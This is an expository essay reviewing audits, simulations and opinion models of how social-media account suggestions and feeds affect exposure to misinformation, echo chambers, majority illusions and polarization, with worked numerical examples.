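An algorithmic feed usually leaves less room for followed accounts. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) gives the sources of the posts that people in the United States saw in Facebook's main feed, leaving out advertisements:

| Source of the post | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Groups the user had joined | 14.3% | 14.6% |
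| Public accounts and pages the user followed | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Recommended posts from unconnected sources | 39.0% | 36.6% |
| Other, such as events and logging errors | 12.8% | 13.8% |

Connected sources supplied about half of all views in the second quarter, and friends alone supplied a fifth. Five years earlier, Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) put the share from family and friends at 57%. The two figures may not be fully comparable. A friend's post in a group, for example, fits two categories, but Meta counts each post in only one, according to the companion guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report*. Still, differences in counting alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

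Suppose half of Ana's feed now comes from accounts she follows. The new account's share depends on how likely the system is to pick one of its posts compared with a post by another of them.

| Ana's feed | New account's share |
|---|---|
| Chronological | 20% |
| Algorithmic, its posts are as likely to appear as others | 10% |
| Algorithmic, its posts are one-fifth as likely to appear | 2% |
| Algorithmic, its posts are three times as likely to appear | 21% |

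An algorithmic feed can therefore show Ana almost none of the posts from an account that posts too much for her taste, or as many as a chronological feed would. Accounts that users follow while using the algorithmic feed also appear in their chronological feed if they switch to it, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

In July 2026, X began showing users' posts more often to their "mutuals", the people they follow who also follow them back. In *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, who said the algorithm had lacked data on mutual ties. As a result, he said, friends appeared less often among the replies to a user's posts, and the reply section felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". Bier called the change a small tweak and expected it to help clusters form around shared interests.

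The change makes a suggestion more valuable if the other person follows back. If Ana follows Hana and Hana follows her back, each becomes more likely to see the other's posts, but Ana gets no such boost from following a celebrity who doesn't follow her back. Suggestions based on shared contacts may gain the most, since people are more likely to follow back when they can see a shared contact.

### The audit of "Who to Follow"

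This arithmetic doesn't show which messages a platform's suggestions bring. Duskin and colleagues studied this on Twitter before and during the US midterm elections of November 2022. They believe theirs was the first audit of Twitter's account suggestions to use the live system instead of a simulation. They created 20 automated accounts and assigned two to each of ten Senate candidates, a Republican and a Democrat from each of five close races. Each account began by following its assigned candidate.

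One account in each pair grew only through suggestions. Twice a day, it followed everyone in the "Who to Follow" box except promoted accounts, then refreshed the page and repeated this. The other account ignored the box. It collected the 200 latest posts in its feed and followed six people its contacts had retweeted, chosen at random but favouring those who appeared most often. Both accounts stopped growing when they followed as many accounts as a typical real follower of the same candidate, which took three to eight weeks.

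The researchers compared these networks with those of 928 real users sampled from the candidates' recent followers. They labelled a followed account as left- or right-leaning if at least 80% of its retweets of political influencers went to that side. All other accounts counted as neutral, including those that never retweeted anything political. The researchers also measured what share of all posts by followed accounts during the week of the election discussed false, misleading or unsupported claims about the vote.

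| First account followed | How the network grew | Contacts on the candidate's side | Posts about misleading election claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Suggestions | 19.6% | 0.21% |
| Republican | Retweeted accounts | 78.9% | 0.74% |
| Republican | Real users | 42.5% | 0.62% |
| Democrat | Suggestions | 40.5% | 0.076% |
| Democrat | Retweeted accounts | 51.2% | 0.065% |
| Democrat | Real users | 46.7% | 0.11% |

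Among accounts that started with a Republican, those that followed suggestions ended up with far fewer right-leaning contacts and far fewer misleading posts than those that grew through retweets. In this group, every account that grew through suggestions was below the median for real users on misleading posts, and every account that grew through retweets was above it. Among accounts that started with a Democrat, the method made little difference to misleading posts.

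The gap is even larger in number of posts. Republican-seeded accounts that followed retweeted people could have seen an average of 1,439 posts about misleading claims that week, compared with 102 for those that followed suggestions. That is 14 times as many, although the share was only three and a half times as high. Much of the difference comes from how often people post, as in Ana's feed. A typical contact posted about 5,200 times a year in the retweet-based networks and 1,900 times in the networks that grew through suggestions.

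Neutral contacts, as well as left-leaning ones, lowered the share of right-leaning contacts, although two of the Republican-seeded accounts did end up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts. Duskin and colleagues' index of ties across party lines was highest for the accounts that followed suggestions. But most of its values match the share of contacts outside the candidate's side minus the share on it, so the index seems to count a neutral comedian the same as a political opponent. The suggestions may have done more to make these networks less political than to mix the two sides.

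The networks built from suggestions were also more tightly connected than those built from retweets, and more of their ties were mutual. Among the contacts of Democratic-seeded accounts, 18% of possible ties existed in the suggestion networks and 7% in the retweet networks. For Republican-seeded accounts, the figures were 19% and 13%.

Researchers often treat such density as a sign of an echo chamber, a group whose members mostly hear their own views repeated. The suggestions created stronger echo chambers by that measure, but the retweet rule created stronger ones when measured by political uniformity, especially on the right. A study that recorded only who followed whom would have misidentified which Republican accounts were surrounded by their own side.

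The audit doesn't show why the suggestions led away from the candidate's party. One possible reason is that Twitter suggested more popular accounts. The typical contact that Twitter suggested had between 230,000 and 400,000 followers, while the typical retweeted contact had fewer than 30,000. Some of the most popular accounts on any platform belong to entertainers and athletes, who may rarely retweet politicians.

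The retweet rule is also an unusual point of comparison, because the automated accounts chose at random among people whom their contacts had retweeted. During an election campaign, such a rule is likely to find active partisans. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of account visibility on Twitter before it became X, attributes the networks that grew without suggestions to "user preferences", although the automated accounts had no preferences. The real users are an imperfect baseline too, since some of them had presumably followed accounts that Twitter suggested. The audit therefore compares two ways of building a network and does not measure what would happen if Twitter removed its suggestions.

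Each group had only five accounts, and one group fell to four after Twitter suspended an account. Because each account started with a single contact, a few early follows could have sent it in an unusual direction. The accounts never liked, replied or posted, so Twitter's ranking model had little data from them. A real user who often likes partisan posts might receive more partisan suggestions. The results also apply to the system as it was in autumn 2022, and by 2024 Twitter had restricted access to its data so much that nobody could repeat the audit.

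### What the accounts actually saw

The audit's shares of misleading posts measure only potential exposure, so the team also recorded what the feeds displayed. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) collected the first 50 posts in both the chronological and the algorithmic feed, twice a day from November 2 to 25, 2022. They had complete data for 18 of the 20 accounts: five with mostly left-leaning contacts, five with mostly right-leaning contacts, and eight in between.

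The researchers scored each post's author from −1 for left-leaning to +1 for right-leaning. The average score was 0.12 further right in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. It differed by 1.54 between accounts with left-leaning contacts and accounts with right-leaning contacts, about 13 times as much. Some difference of this kind is inevitable in a chronological feed, but the choice of contacts also strongly affected the algorithmic feed. Twitter's system chose posts using both a user's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, so a new tie could also change which strangers' posts the user saw.

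Even the chronological feeds leaned further left than an account's contacts did on average when those contacts were left-leaning, and further right when they were right-leaning. This is probably because the more partisan contacts posted more often.

Whether the algorithm exposed users to more misinformation depended on the measure. Accounts with right-leaning contacts saw at least one post about an election rumour on 14% of visits to the chronological feed and 28% of visits to the algorithmic one. The researchers found no clear effect for the other accounts. But accounts with right-leaning contacts saw at least one link to an unreliable website on 93% of chronological visits and only 27% of algorithmic visits.

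The second result arose mainly because the algorithm showed few links of any kind. Accounts with left-leaning contacts saw links in 19% of posts in the chronological feed and 1% in the algorithmic one. Among the remaining links, the share leading to unreliable sites rose from 4% to 9% for these accounts and from 11% to 20% for those with mixed contacts. For accounts with right-leaning contacts, the share stayed at around 30%. A user who followed a news site that mainly posted links could therefore see much less of it after switching to the algorithmic feed, whether or not the site was reliable. Politicians' share of posts, however, rose from 2.9% to 5.4%.

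A later audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, which Duskin and colleagues discuss, examined X during the 2024 presidential election. It also found that a user's network strongly influenced their feed, and that accounts that followed nobody received slightly right-leaning posts. Both studies tested feeds, so the 2022 audit of "Who to Follow" remains the main evidence from a live platform about the political effects of account suggestions.

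### The first account a user follows

Networks can have a strong political slant even when neither the user nor a suggestion system chooses contacts for their politics. Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2020), in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, ran 15 automated Twitter accounts from July to December 2019. All used the same program and differed only in the first account they followed. Three started with each of five news sources: the left-wing magazine The Nation, The Washington Post, USA Today, The Wall Street Journal and the right-wing site Breitbart News.

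Each bot then followed five random accounts that its news source followed and five of the source's followers. After that, it posted, liked, replied, followed and unfollowed at random, usually 20 to 30 times a day. The program could not distinguish conservative posts from liberal ones.

After five months, the bots that had started with Breitbart were in dense, mostly conservative networks. Nearly 15% of the links in their feeds led to sites known for false or misleading content, a higher share than in any other group, even though the researchers did not count Breitbart as one of these sites. The bots that had started with The Nation gained followers more slowly than these bots and drifted towards the political centre. A later follow could still change a bot's network, as when one that had started with The Wall Street Journal happened to follow CNN and ended up among mostly liberal accounts.

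Since the bots had no political tastes, the differences must have come from their surroundings. A bot that follows a conservative account is exposed to others through it, because conservative accounts tend to follow and repost one another. The retweet rule in Duskin and colleagues' audit also led Republican-seeded accounts toward other conservative accounts.

Chen and colleagues point out that the bot experiment did not test account suggestions. In the 2022 audit, Twitter's suggestions moved most accounts away from the party they had started with. This is evidence that a new user's first accepted suggestion does not determine everything that follows, even though later suggestions depend on it. Neither study can show how often a first follow has a lasting effect, because the bot experiment had three bots per news source and the audit had about five accounts per group.

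### Misinformation in a simulated network

*Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?* (Tommasel and Menczer, 2022) simulated how suggestions might affect people who share false claims. It used 112,433 tweets from 2020 about COVID-19 claims that fact-checkers had assessed. Its network connected 20,154 users who had replied to, mentioned, quoted or retweeted one another, whether or not they followed each other. Users counted as spreaders if more than half of their tweets in the data concerned false claims.

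Six methods each suggested ten people to every user. In the simulation, users accepted every suggestion and dropped their oldest tie each time. After each new tie, the program picked a user at random and checked a few of that user's contacts. If all of those contacts were spreaders, the user became one, and if none were, the user became a non-spreader. Otherwise, the user stayed the same.

| Source of new contacts | Spreaders among the new contacts | Spreaders at the end |
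|---|---|---|
| Users' actual later interactions | 18% | 34.5% |
| Random choice | 38% | 4.2% |
| Similar posts | 37% | 20.0% |
| Friends of friends | 20% | 36.7% |
| Popular users | 16% | 36.6% |
| A score based on shared neighbours | 16% | 36.8% |
| Learned patterns of interaction | 16% | 36.9% |

The two methods that suggested the most spreaders left the fewest at the end. An invented example, in which the program checks three of a user's contacts, helps explain why. If a third of the user's contacts are spreaders, all three will be spreaders about 4% of the time and none will be 30% of the time, so the user is much more likely to stop spreading than to start. If nine-tenths of the contacts are spreaders, all three will be spreaders 73% of the time. Random suggestions scattered spreaders among other users and broke up the groups that could keep them spreading. Tommasel and Menczer conclude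 that spreaders need to be well connected to have an effect, and that suggesting many of them is not enough.

That conclusion depends heavily on the rule that contacts must agree. Suggesting accounts at random or by similar posts also turned the most users into spreaders at some point in the simulation (52%), though most later changed back. These methods could look like the most harmful if people kept believing a false claim they had once shared, or if one convincing post were enough to change someone's mind.

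The simulation and the Twitter audit agree more closely on exposure. Friend-of-friend suggestions included only slightly more spreaders than users' actual later contacts, and suggestions of popular users included slightly fewer. In these data, the most popular users were mostly not spreaders. If they had been, the same methods would have promoted misinformation, because none of the methods accounts for whether a person is trustworthy.

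### How a minority can look like a majority

New ties can also change how common an opinion seems, even when every post is accurate. In *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) named the effect in which a view that few people hold is the most common one among many users' contacts.

In a hypothetical network of 12 people, only Gil and Hana oppose cycle lanes. Both are well known, and each of the other ten people follows both of them and one ordinary user. Gil and Hana follow nobody. Opponents make up only 17% of the network, but they are two of the three accounts that each of the ten follows. If the only opponents were instead two ordinary users with one follower each, nobody would follow more than one opponent.

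Posting habits can strengthen the illusion. If Gil and Hana each post 50 times a day and the third contact posts four times, opponents of cycle lanes write 96% of the posts in a chronological feed.

The average size of the effect depends on the follower counts of the people who hold the view. If p is the share of accounts that hold it, d₁ is their average follower count and d is the average for all accounts, then the share of follows that lead to someone with that view is

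$$q=p\times\frac{d_1}{d}$$

For Gil and Hana, p is 1/6, d₁ is 10 and d is 2.5, so q is two-thirds. In a larger network, suppose 5% of accounts hold a view and average 400 followers each, while the average across all accounts is 100. Then 20% of follows go to accounts that hold the view. If suggestions add 200 followers to each of these accounts and none to the others, the overall average rises to 110 and the view's share of follows rises to 27%, so the view looks more common even though the same 5% of accounts hold it.

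Suggestions that favour popular accounts, as Twitter's did after 2010, will therefore make a view look more common than it is only if popular accounts are more likely than others to hold it, and will make it look rarer if they are less likely to.

The illusion can occur in small groups too. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) illustrates it with real friendships in a karate club of 34 members and a hypothetical unpopular belief. If eight particular members held the belief, 24 of the other 26 would find it among at least half of their friends. The illusion is stronger if popular people hold the rare view and if they mostly have ties to less popular people. It could also help the view spread if people adopt opinions once enough of their friends hold them.

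Measuring the illusion is simple if everyone's opinion is known, because a program only has to count the opinions among each user's contacts. It is much harder to determine whether any distribution of opinions would mislead a given share of a network's users. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026) cites proofs that this second problem is NP-complete, even in networks where nobody has more than six ties. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly, so a platform has no general shortcut for checking whether a new set of suggestions makes its network vulnerable.

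The feed can add its own distortions. Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024), in *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations*, simulated about 173,000 users on a network built from Twitter data. They randomly gave some users a trait, which could stand for an opinion, and measured how often it appeared in the feeds of 5,599 users. Two feeds that learned from likes showed the trait less often than its true frequency and concentrated on a narrower set of people. A random feed came closer to the true frequency, as did one that chose posts to keep the average follower count similar for users with and without the trait.

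A learned feed could therefore hide a minority view that a user's ties would have revealed. But Bartley and colleagues assigned the trait at random, so popular users were no more likely to have it than anyone else, and the simulation did not test how these feeds handle a view that is especially common among celebrities.

Users may also misjudge a feed that shows a minority in its true proportion. Bartley and colleagues cite experiments by Kardosh and others in which people looked at a grid of faces and then estimated how many belonged to a minority group. Members of both the majority and the minority guessed too high.

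## What opinion models predict

A new tie changes which posts reach Ana, but it changes her opinion only if she responds to them. Opinion models represent that response with a fixed rule. Researchers give every simulated account a number for its opinion, connect the accounts and apply the rule repeatedly. They can run the same network with and without suggestions, but the outcome depends on the rule, and the common rules give different results when accounts with opposing opinions come into contact.

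### Rules for changing an opinion

The simplest rule is the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with the average of their own and their contacts' opinions. Suppose A and B are friends who support cycle lanes, at +1, and C and D are friends who oppose them, at −1. As long as no tie joins the two pairs, nobody's opinion changes. If B and C become friends, B drops to 1/3 and C rises to −1/3 in the first round. Eventually all four settle at 0. A single tie between the camps is enough to end the disagreement, although it may take a long time.

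Real disagreements often last, so many researchers prefer the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Each person has an initial opinion, s, which never changes, and an expressed opinion, z, which does. The expressed opinion settles at the average of the person's initial opinion and their friends' expressed opinions:

$$z_i=\frac{s_i+\sum_{j\in N(i)}z_j}{1+k_i}$$

Here N(i) is the set of i's friends and k is the number of friends. This version uses unit weights, so each friend counts as much as the initial opinion. Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, chose this model partly because, according to a survey they cite, it is the only opinion model whose predictions have been confirmed by a sustained line of human experiments.

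In bounded-confidence models, people ignore opinions that are too far from their own. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with opinions from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.2. A reader moves a fifth of the way towards any opinion within that distance. Someone at 0.5 who reads a post by someone at 0.6 moves to 0.52, but a post by someone at 0.8 has no effect. Connecting two groups with distant opinions therefore doesn't change those opinions by itself. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) changed a similar model so that people close in opinion were more likely to meet, as they might be on a platform, and found that this split opinions further.

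In other models, contact can push opinions apart. In Araújo (2026), *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, opinions run from −1 to +1. Readers move towards opinions less than 0.3 away, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from any that are more distant. Someone at 0.2 moves towards a post at 0.4, ignores one at −0.3 and moves away from one at −0.8. Araújo describes the evidence for repulsion as mixed. Some analyses of networks over time support it, but laboratory experiments have found little sign of it.

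Opinions can also split into two camps without repulsion. In the model from *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, people influence one another through arguments. Those who mostly talk to like-minded people keep hearing arguments for the side they already favour, so both sides become more extreme.

### One new friendship

The four accounts give a different result under the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The table shows where their opinions settle before and after B and C become friends.

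| | Ties A–B and C–D | B–C added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5/7 |
| B | 1 | 3/7 |
| C | −1 | −3/7 |
| D | −1 | −5/7 |
| Variance of opinions | 1 | 17/49 (0.35) |
| Disagreement across ties | 0 | 44/49 (0.90) |

These values satisfy the formula. A averages her initial opinion with B's expressed one, which gives (1 + 3/7)/2 = 5/7. B's initial opinion and the expressed opinions of A and C average to (1 + 5/7 − 3/7)/3 = 3/7. By symmetry, C expresses −3/7 and D expresses −5/7.

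Disagreement across ties is the sum of the squared differences between friends. It was 0 while everyone's only friend agreed with them. Now A and B differ by 2/7, B and C by 6/7, and C and D by 2/7, so the sum is (4 + 36 + 4)/49. Opinions have moved closer together, but friends now disagree, so a researcher who measured only disagreement across ties would conclude that the new friendship had made matters worse.

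Wang and Kleinberg add the two measures together and call the total conflict. They measure polarization as the sum of squared distances from the average opinion, which is four times the variance here. Conflict therefore falls from 4 to 68/49 + 44/49, or 16/7. They proved that adding a mutual tie never increases conflict in this model, whichever two people it joins. The change is

$$\Delta C=-\frac{(z_i-z_j)^2}{1+r_{ij}}$$

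where r measures how far apart the two people are in the existing network. For B and C, the difference in opinion is 2 and r is 4/3, so conflict falls by 12/7. The formula favours ties between people who express very different opinions but are already close in the network. A tie between two people who express the same opinion changes nothing.

The guarantee covers only the total, so polarization can rise. Suppose E starts at +1 and has two friends who start at −0.8, while F starts at −1 and has two friends who start at +0.8. E settles at 0.1 and her friends at −0.35, and F's side settles at the same values with opposite signs. If E and F become friends, E drops to 0.05, and her friends, whom she now pulls up less, drop to −0.375. The variance of all six opinions rises from 0.085 to 0.095. Conflict still falls slightly, from 1.32 to 1.30, because friends now disagree less.

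When conflict falls in this model, what Wang and Kleinberg call unhappiness rises. Unhappiness is the disagreement between friends plus the squared distance between each person's initial and expressed opinions. Among A, B, C and D, it rises from 0 to 12/7, exactly as much as conflict falls. They proved that the two always add up to the same total, so any change to the network that reduces one increases the other. They call this a paradox and leave it unresolved. But the measure counts every change of mind as unhappiness, and someone who has heard a good argument may not be unhappy about changing their mind.

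### One-way follows and the average opinion

Mutual ties never move the average opinion in this model. We can show this by multiplying both sides of the formula for z by 1 + k and adding up the results for everyone. Each person's expressed opinion then appears 1 + k times on the left and k times on the right, once for each friend who takes it into account. Cancelling the k copies on both sides shows that the expressed opinions add up to the same total as the initial ones. New friendships can bring opinions closer together or push them further apart, but any shift in one direction comes with an equal shift in the other.

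One-way follows can change the average opinion. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the model in which influence can run in only one direction. Suppose one account is at 1 and three are at 0, so the average is 0.25. If all three follow the first account, each settles at (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The first follows nobody and stays at 1, so the average rises to 0.625. If the same three ties were friendships, the first account would drop to 0.4, the others would rise to 0.2, and the average would still be 0.25. On a platform built on follows, whoever chooses the suggestions could therefore favour ties that spread a particular opinion.

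The guarantee about conflict does not hold for follows either. If only one of the three accounts follows the first, polarization falls from 0.75 to 0.69, but the new tie adds a disagreement of 0.25, so conflict rises to 0.94. The theorem fits Facebook friendships better than follows on X.

### Ordinary suggestions on real networks

Wang and Kleinberg used data from Reddit and Twitter to measure how much conflict ordinary suggestions remove. They hid 100 real ties, mixed them with 100 to 1,000 pairs of accounts that had no tie, and scored all the pairs with 13 methods. Only the real ties could join the network, so a wrong guess had no effect. They then rated each method from 0 to 1 by dividing its reduction in conflict by the largest reduction possible with the same total weight of ties.

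On Reddit, one graph neural network scored up to 0.95 in the easiest test, while Jaccard similarity mostly scored below 0.2. Some, but not all, of the more accurate methods reduced conflict more. Accuracy was bound to help somewhat, because wrong guesses had no effect. No method could have increased conflict, because the test only added mutual ties.

### Suggestions based on shared contacts

Other researchers assume that attention is limited, so a user who gains a contact loses touch with an old one. This assumption can reverse the result. In the example with four accounts, if C drops B and befriends someone who already agrees with him, the two camps separate again.

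Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, simulated suggestions based on how many contacts two users shared, regardless of their opinions. The network still divided into close-knit communities whose views could diverge. According to the researchers' summary for the University of Amsterdam, isolated communities can sustain different opinions because their members encounter few other views. Users in this model can therefore end up surrounded by people who agree with them without anyone having wanted that. The researchers also simulated a population where contact with the other side moved some people towards it and others away from it. In that population, connecting people who shared few contacts made opinions more moderate.

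Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, extended this model. In each round, every user receives one suggestion, accepts it and drops an existing tie at random. Everyone then updates their opinion, x, at the same time:

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=0.99\,x_i+0.1\times\text{average of }\tanh(0.3\,x_j)\text{ over }i\text{'s contacts}$$

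The values of tanh always lie between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of people with extreme views. Without influence from others, an opinion slowly fades to 0.

The chance of suggesting an account depends on how many contacts it shares with the user, raised to the power η. Leaving aside a small random element, an account with four shared contacts is twice as likely to appear as one with two if η is 1, and eight times as likely if η is 3. Closeness of opinion also affects the chance, with its own exponent, β. A weight, ρ, sets how much opinions count compared with shared contacts.

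Suggestions that relied strongly on either similar opinions or shared contacts produced polarization, measured as the standard deviation of opinions. Matching by opinion split the network into two separate camps of about equal size, while matching by shared contacts produced one large group and many small communities cut off from it. Polarization was lower with shared contacts because most people were on the same side. Networks also broke apart more easily when suggestions relied on opinions.

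In this model, people can have low polarization and still hold extreme opinions. On a fixed, connected network, the rule brings everyone to the same opinion, about 9.95 or −9.95 on a scale from −10 to 10. Dantas Franco and colleagues therefore also measured radicalization, the average distance from 0. When suggestions relied strongly on similar opinions, radicalization was lowest if shared contacts also counted a little, with η below 0.4 and ρ between 0.5 and 0.75. Under these conditions, the network stayed connected and milder versions of both opinions persisted.

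This does not contradict Santos and colleagues, whose suggestions did not match people by opinion. Two people with a shared contact may disagree, so suggestions based on shared contacts can preserve some ties that opinion matching would eliminate. Variety in the suggestions may also explain part of the benefit. When η is 0.3, an account with four shared contacts is only 1.23 times as likely to be suggested as one with two, so the suggestions are much closer to random than in the strongly polarized runs.

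### Where the network starts

Cinus and colleagues varied the starting network in their model. Each network had 400 accounts and about 5,500 follows, but the networks differed in how many users held their community's opinion instead of a random one, and in how many ties crossed between communities. Suggestions came from a version of Jaccard similarity, personalized PageRank, Twitter's 2013 method, or a program that matched people by opinion. Users dropped one existing follow for each new one.

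The researchers measured echo chambers by the correlation between users' opinions and the average opinion of the accounts they followed. A value of 1 means that people hear only their own view. The researchers ran 500 simulations of each combination and compared them with simulations in which ties never changed.

All four methods strengthened echo chambers when more than half of the users shared their community's opinion and many ties still crossed between communities. If few users shared it, the effect was small or slightly negative. If the communities were already nearly separate, the methods could strengthen echo chambers little further, and personalized PageRank and Twitter's method sometimes mixed the communities.

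The table gives the results for personalized PageRank with the bounded-confidence rule. In the last column, users were more likely to drop accounts they disagreed with.

| Users who share their community's opinion | Ties between communities | Change in correlation, random unfollowing | Change in correlation, unfollowing by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Many | −0.03 | +0.64 |
| 20% | Few | −0.02 | +0.39 |
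| 80% | Many | +0.08 | +0.76 |
| 80% | Few | 0.00 | +0.08 |

Whom users unfollowed mattered far more than the starting network. Nobody unfollowed anyone in the comparison runs, so the last column shows the combined effect of suggestions and selective unfollowing. The contrast with random unfollowing suggests that most of this effect comes from users' choices of whom to unfollow.

The results also depended on the measure. Cinus and colleagues measured how rarely a random walk crossed between users with opinions below 0.5 and users with opinions above it. Personalized PageRank increased this separation by 0.13 in networks with many ties between communities, whether or not users shared their community's opinion. The Jaccard method usually reduced it slightly. The finding that suggestions do harm only in homophilic networks therefore holds for echo chambers but not for this broader separation.

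The researchers repeated the simulations with a very different rule, in which one side is right. Users behave like doctors who try a new drug, share their results and update their beliefs according to the evidence. The overall patterns were similar, so they do not depend on bounded confidence alone.

### Language models instead of a formula

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' simulation, which compared added ties with added posts, uses a language model instead of a formula to update opinions. The model receives each post along with a description of the recipient's view and stubbornness, then outputs the recipient's new view. Polarization is measured as the variance of these views.

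After 200 posts about remote work, polarization averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Adding ties between people with many shared contacts increased it least (95% confidence interval for the increase: 0.013 to 0.095), and showing posts to extra readers chosen partly for similar opinions increased it most (0.044 to 0.206). These intervals overlap widely, so the difference is weak evidence that recommending posts polarizes people more than recommending accounts.

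Recommendations also gave users more to read, because the 200 added ties raised the number of ties per user from about five to about nine. To account for this, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also measured opinions once users had read as many posts as in the full run without recommendations, which happened after 113 posts on average.

| Condition | Increase in polarization after 200 posts | Polarization at equal exposure | Increase at equal exposure |
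|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 0.64 | – |
| Added ties, shared contacts | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Added posts, opinions and network | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The other two conditions, at 0.68 and 0.69, were also close to the baseline at equal exposure. Results typically varied by about 0.15 from run to run, and there were only ten runs, so the remaining gaps are uncertain. At least part of the original effect came from the number of posts people read, regardless of who wrote them.

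The language models' own tendencies also affect the outcome. In separate tests, simulated recipients moved further towards their own side after 27% to 40% of messages from the other side, depending on the model. Adding a dismissive sentence to the end of a post cut the share of opponents who moved towards its author from 53% to 27%. Some models also drifted towards one side of the issue whatever messages they were given. It is unclear how closely any of this matches what people would do.

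In another simulation with language models, *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, the agents chose their own contacts, formed like-minded groups and polarized. When random or fixed networks replaced the ones they had chosen, one camp came to dominate instead. The choice of contacts had a large effect on the result, as unfollowing did in Cinus and colleagues' simulation.

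### Why the results conflict

The five studies of suggestions make quite different assumptions:

| Study | How opinions change | Which suggestions users accept | Does a new tie replace an old one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | Contacts attract; in some runs, some people move away from the other side | All | Yes |
| Cinus and colleagues | Nearby opinions attract, or people learn from evidence | More often those with high scores | Yes |
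| Wang and Kleinberg | Average of initial opinion and friends' opinions | Only ties that existed in the real network | No |
| Dantas Franco and colleagues | Contacts attract, with limited influence from extremes | All | Yes |
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | A language model decides | All | No |

The effect of friend-of-friend suggestions depends on the network's starting homophily, or how much its users already connect with like-minded people. These suggestions find like-minded people in a homophilic network but may introduce people with opposing views in a mixed one. A live system can also behave differently from any of the simple methods. In 2022, following Twitter's suggestions produced less partisan networks than following retweeted accounts did.

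The ranking of platforms by how much they polarize users can reverse depending on whether opponents attract or repel each other. Araújo simulated 200 users, each reading ten accounts chosen by the platform. When opinions could only attract, choosing accounts without regard to opinion brought users' opinions closer together, while choosing similar accounts preserved echo chambers. When distant opinions repelled, the platform that ignored opinion became the most polarizing. Its variance of opinions reached 0.98 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.66 on the platform that chose similar accounts.

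The camps separate faster on the opinion-blind platform because opponents meet more often there. Suppose two equal camps have formed, with opinions at 0.6 and −0.6. The opinion-blind platform gives half of each user's slots to the other camp. The similarity-based platform gives only 0.8%, so the camps initially move apart about 60 times more slowly, though they still separate. On the opinion-blind platform, people become as polarized as possible while still reading both sides equally, so they polarize without echo chambers.

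In the model of affective polarization in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, two parties of about equal size can reach agreement if everyone sees a representative sample of the population, but they may polarize if the network shows people too much of the other party. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* cites Mäs and Bischofberger's finding that whether personalization polarizes people depends largely on the opinion model used.

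Even without repulsion, it matters which content people share with their contacts. *The Polarization Paradox* (Campbell, Leister and colleagues, 2025) models people who pass on only content that suits their politics. Depending on the network and the mix of views, this can leave only centrist content or only extreme content in circulation. A formula that averages the opinions of a user's contacts leaves out this effect because it treats everyone's opinion as equally visible.

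Assumptions about which suggestions users accept matter most when a study compares suggestions people would welcome with ones they would probably ignore. If simulated users accept every suggestion, an introduction to an opponent has as much chance to change their opinions as an introduction to a friend's friend. On a real platform, users would probably ignore more of the introductions to opponents.

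### Choosing ties to reduce polarization

A platform that can estimate users' opinions could suggest ties that bring those opinions closer together. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks via Link Recommendation* (Zhu et al., 2021) presents a greedy algorithm for choosing these ties. The algorithm adds the tie that helps most, recalculates and repeats, because testing every possible combination of ties would take far too long on a large network. The paper also presents a faster version for large networks.

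Suppose B and C are already friends in the four-account example. Under Wang and Kleinberg's formula, a tie between A and C would reduce conflict by 0.69, and one between A and D by 0.95. A greedy algorithm would therefore suggest D to A. With that tie, all four opinions would settle at 1/3 or −1/3, and the variance would fall from 17/49 to 1/9. But A and D have no friends in common, so a system that suggests only friends of friends would never suggest D to A.

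A may also decline the suggestion. Suggesting D is better than suggesting C only if A is at least 72% as likely to accept D as C, since 0.69/0.95 is about 0.72. The lack of a shared contact with D could bring that figure down almost to 72%. In Mosleh and colleagues' experiment on X, people without a visible shared contact followed back about 74% as often as people with one. If A is also reluctant to befriend D because they disagree, C is the better suggestion, even though a tie with him would change less.

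Wang and Kleinberg's test shows the same problem on real networks. One of their 13 methods chose the ties that would reduce conflict most, regardless of whether they were plausible. It was the worst at finding real ties, so most of its suggestions would have been useless to a platform. Yet it usually reduced conflict more than any other method, because the few real ties it found were so effective. A platform could look for such ties among the suggestions people are already likely to accept.

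Cinus and colleagues tested a smaller change, keeping personalized PageRank but replacing some of its suggestions with random accounts, popular accounts or people with different opinions. All three reduced echo chambers, and replacing even a small share was enough to reverse the system's effect. Suggesting people with different opinions worked best in the simulation, but the researchers expected real users to be particularly unlikely to follow them. Popular accounts are easier to accept, though they worked slightly less well than random ones.

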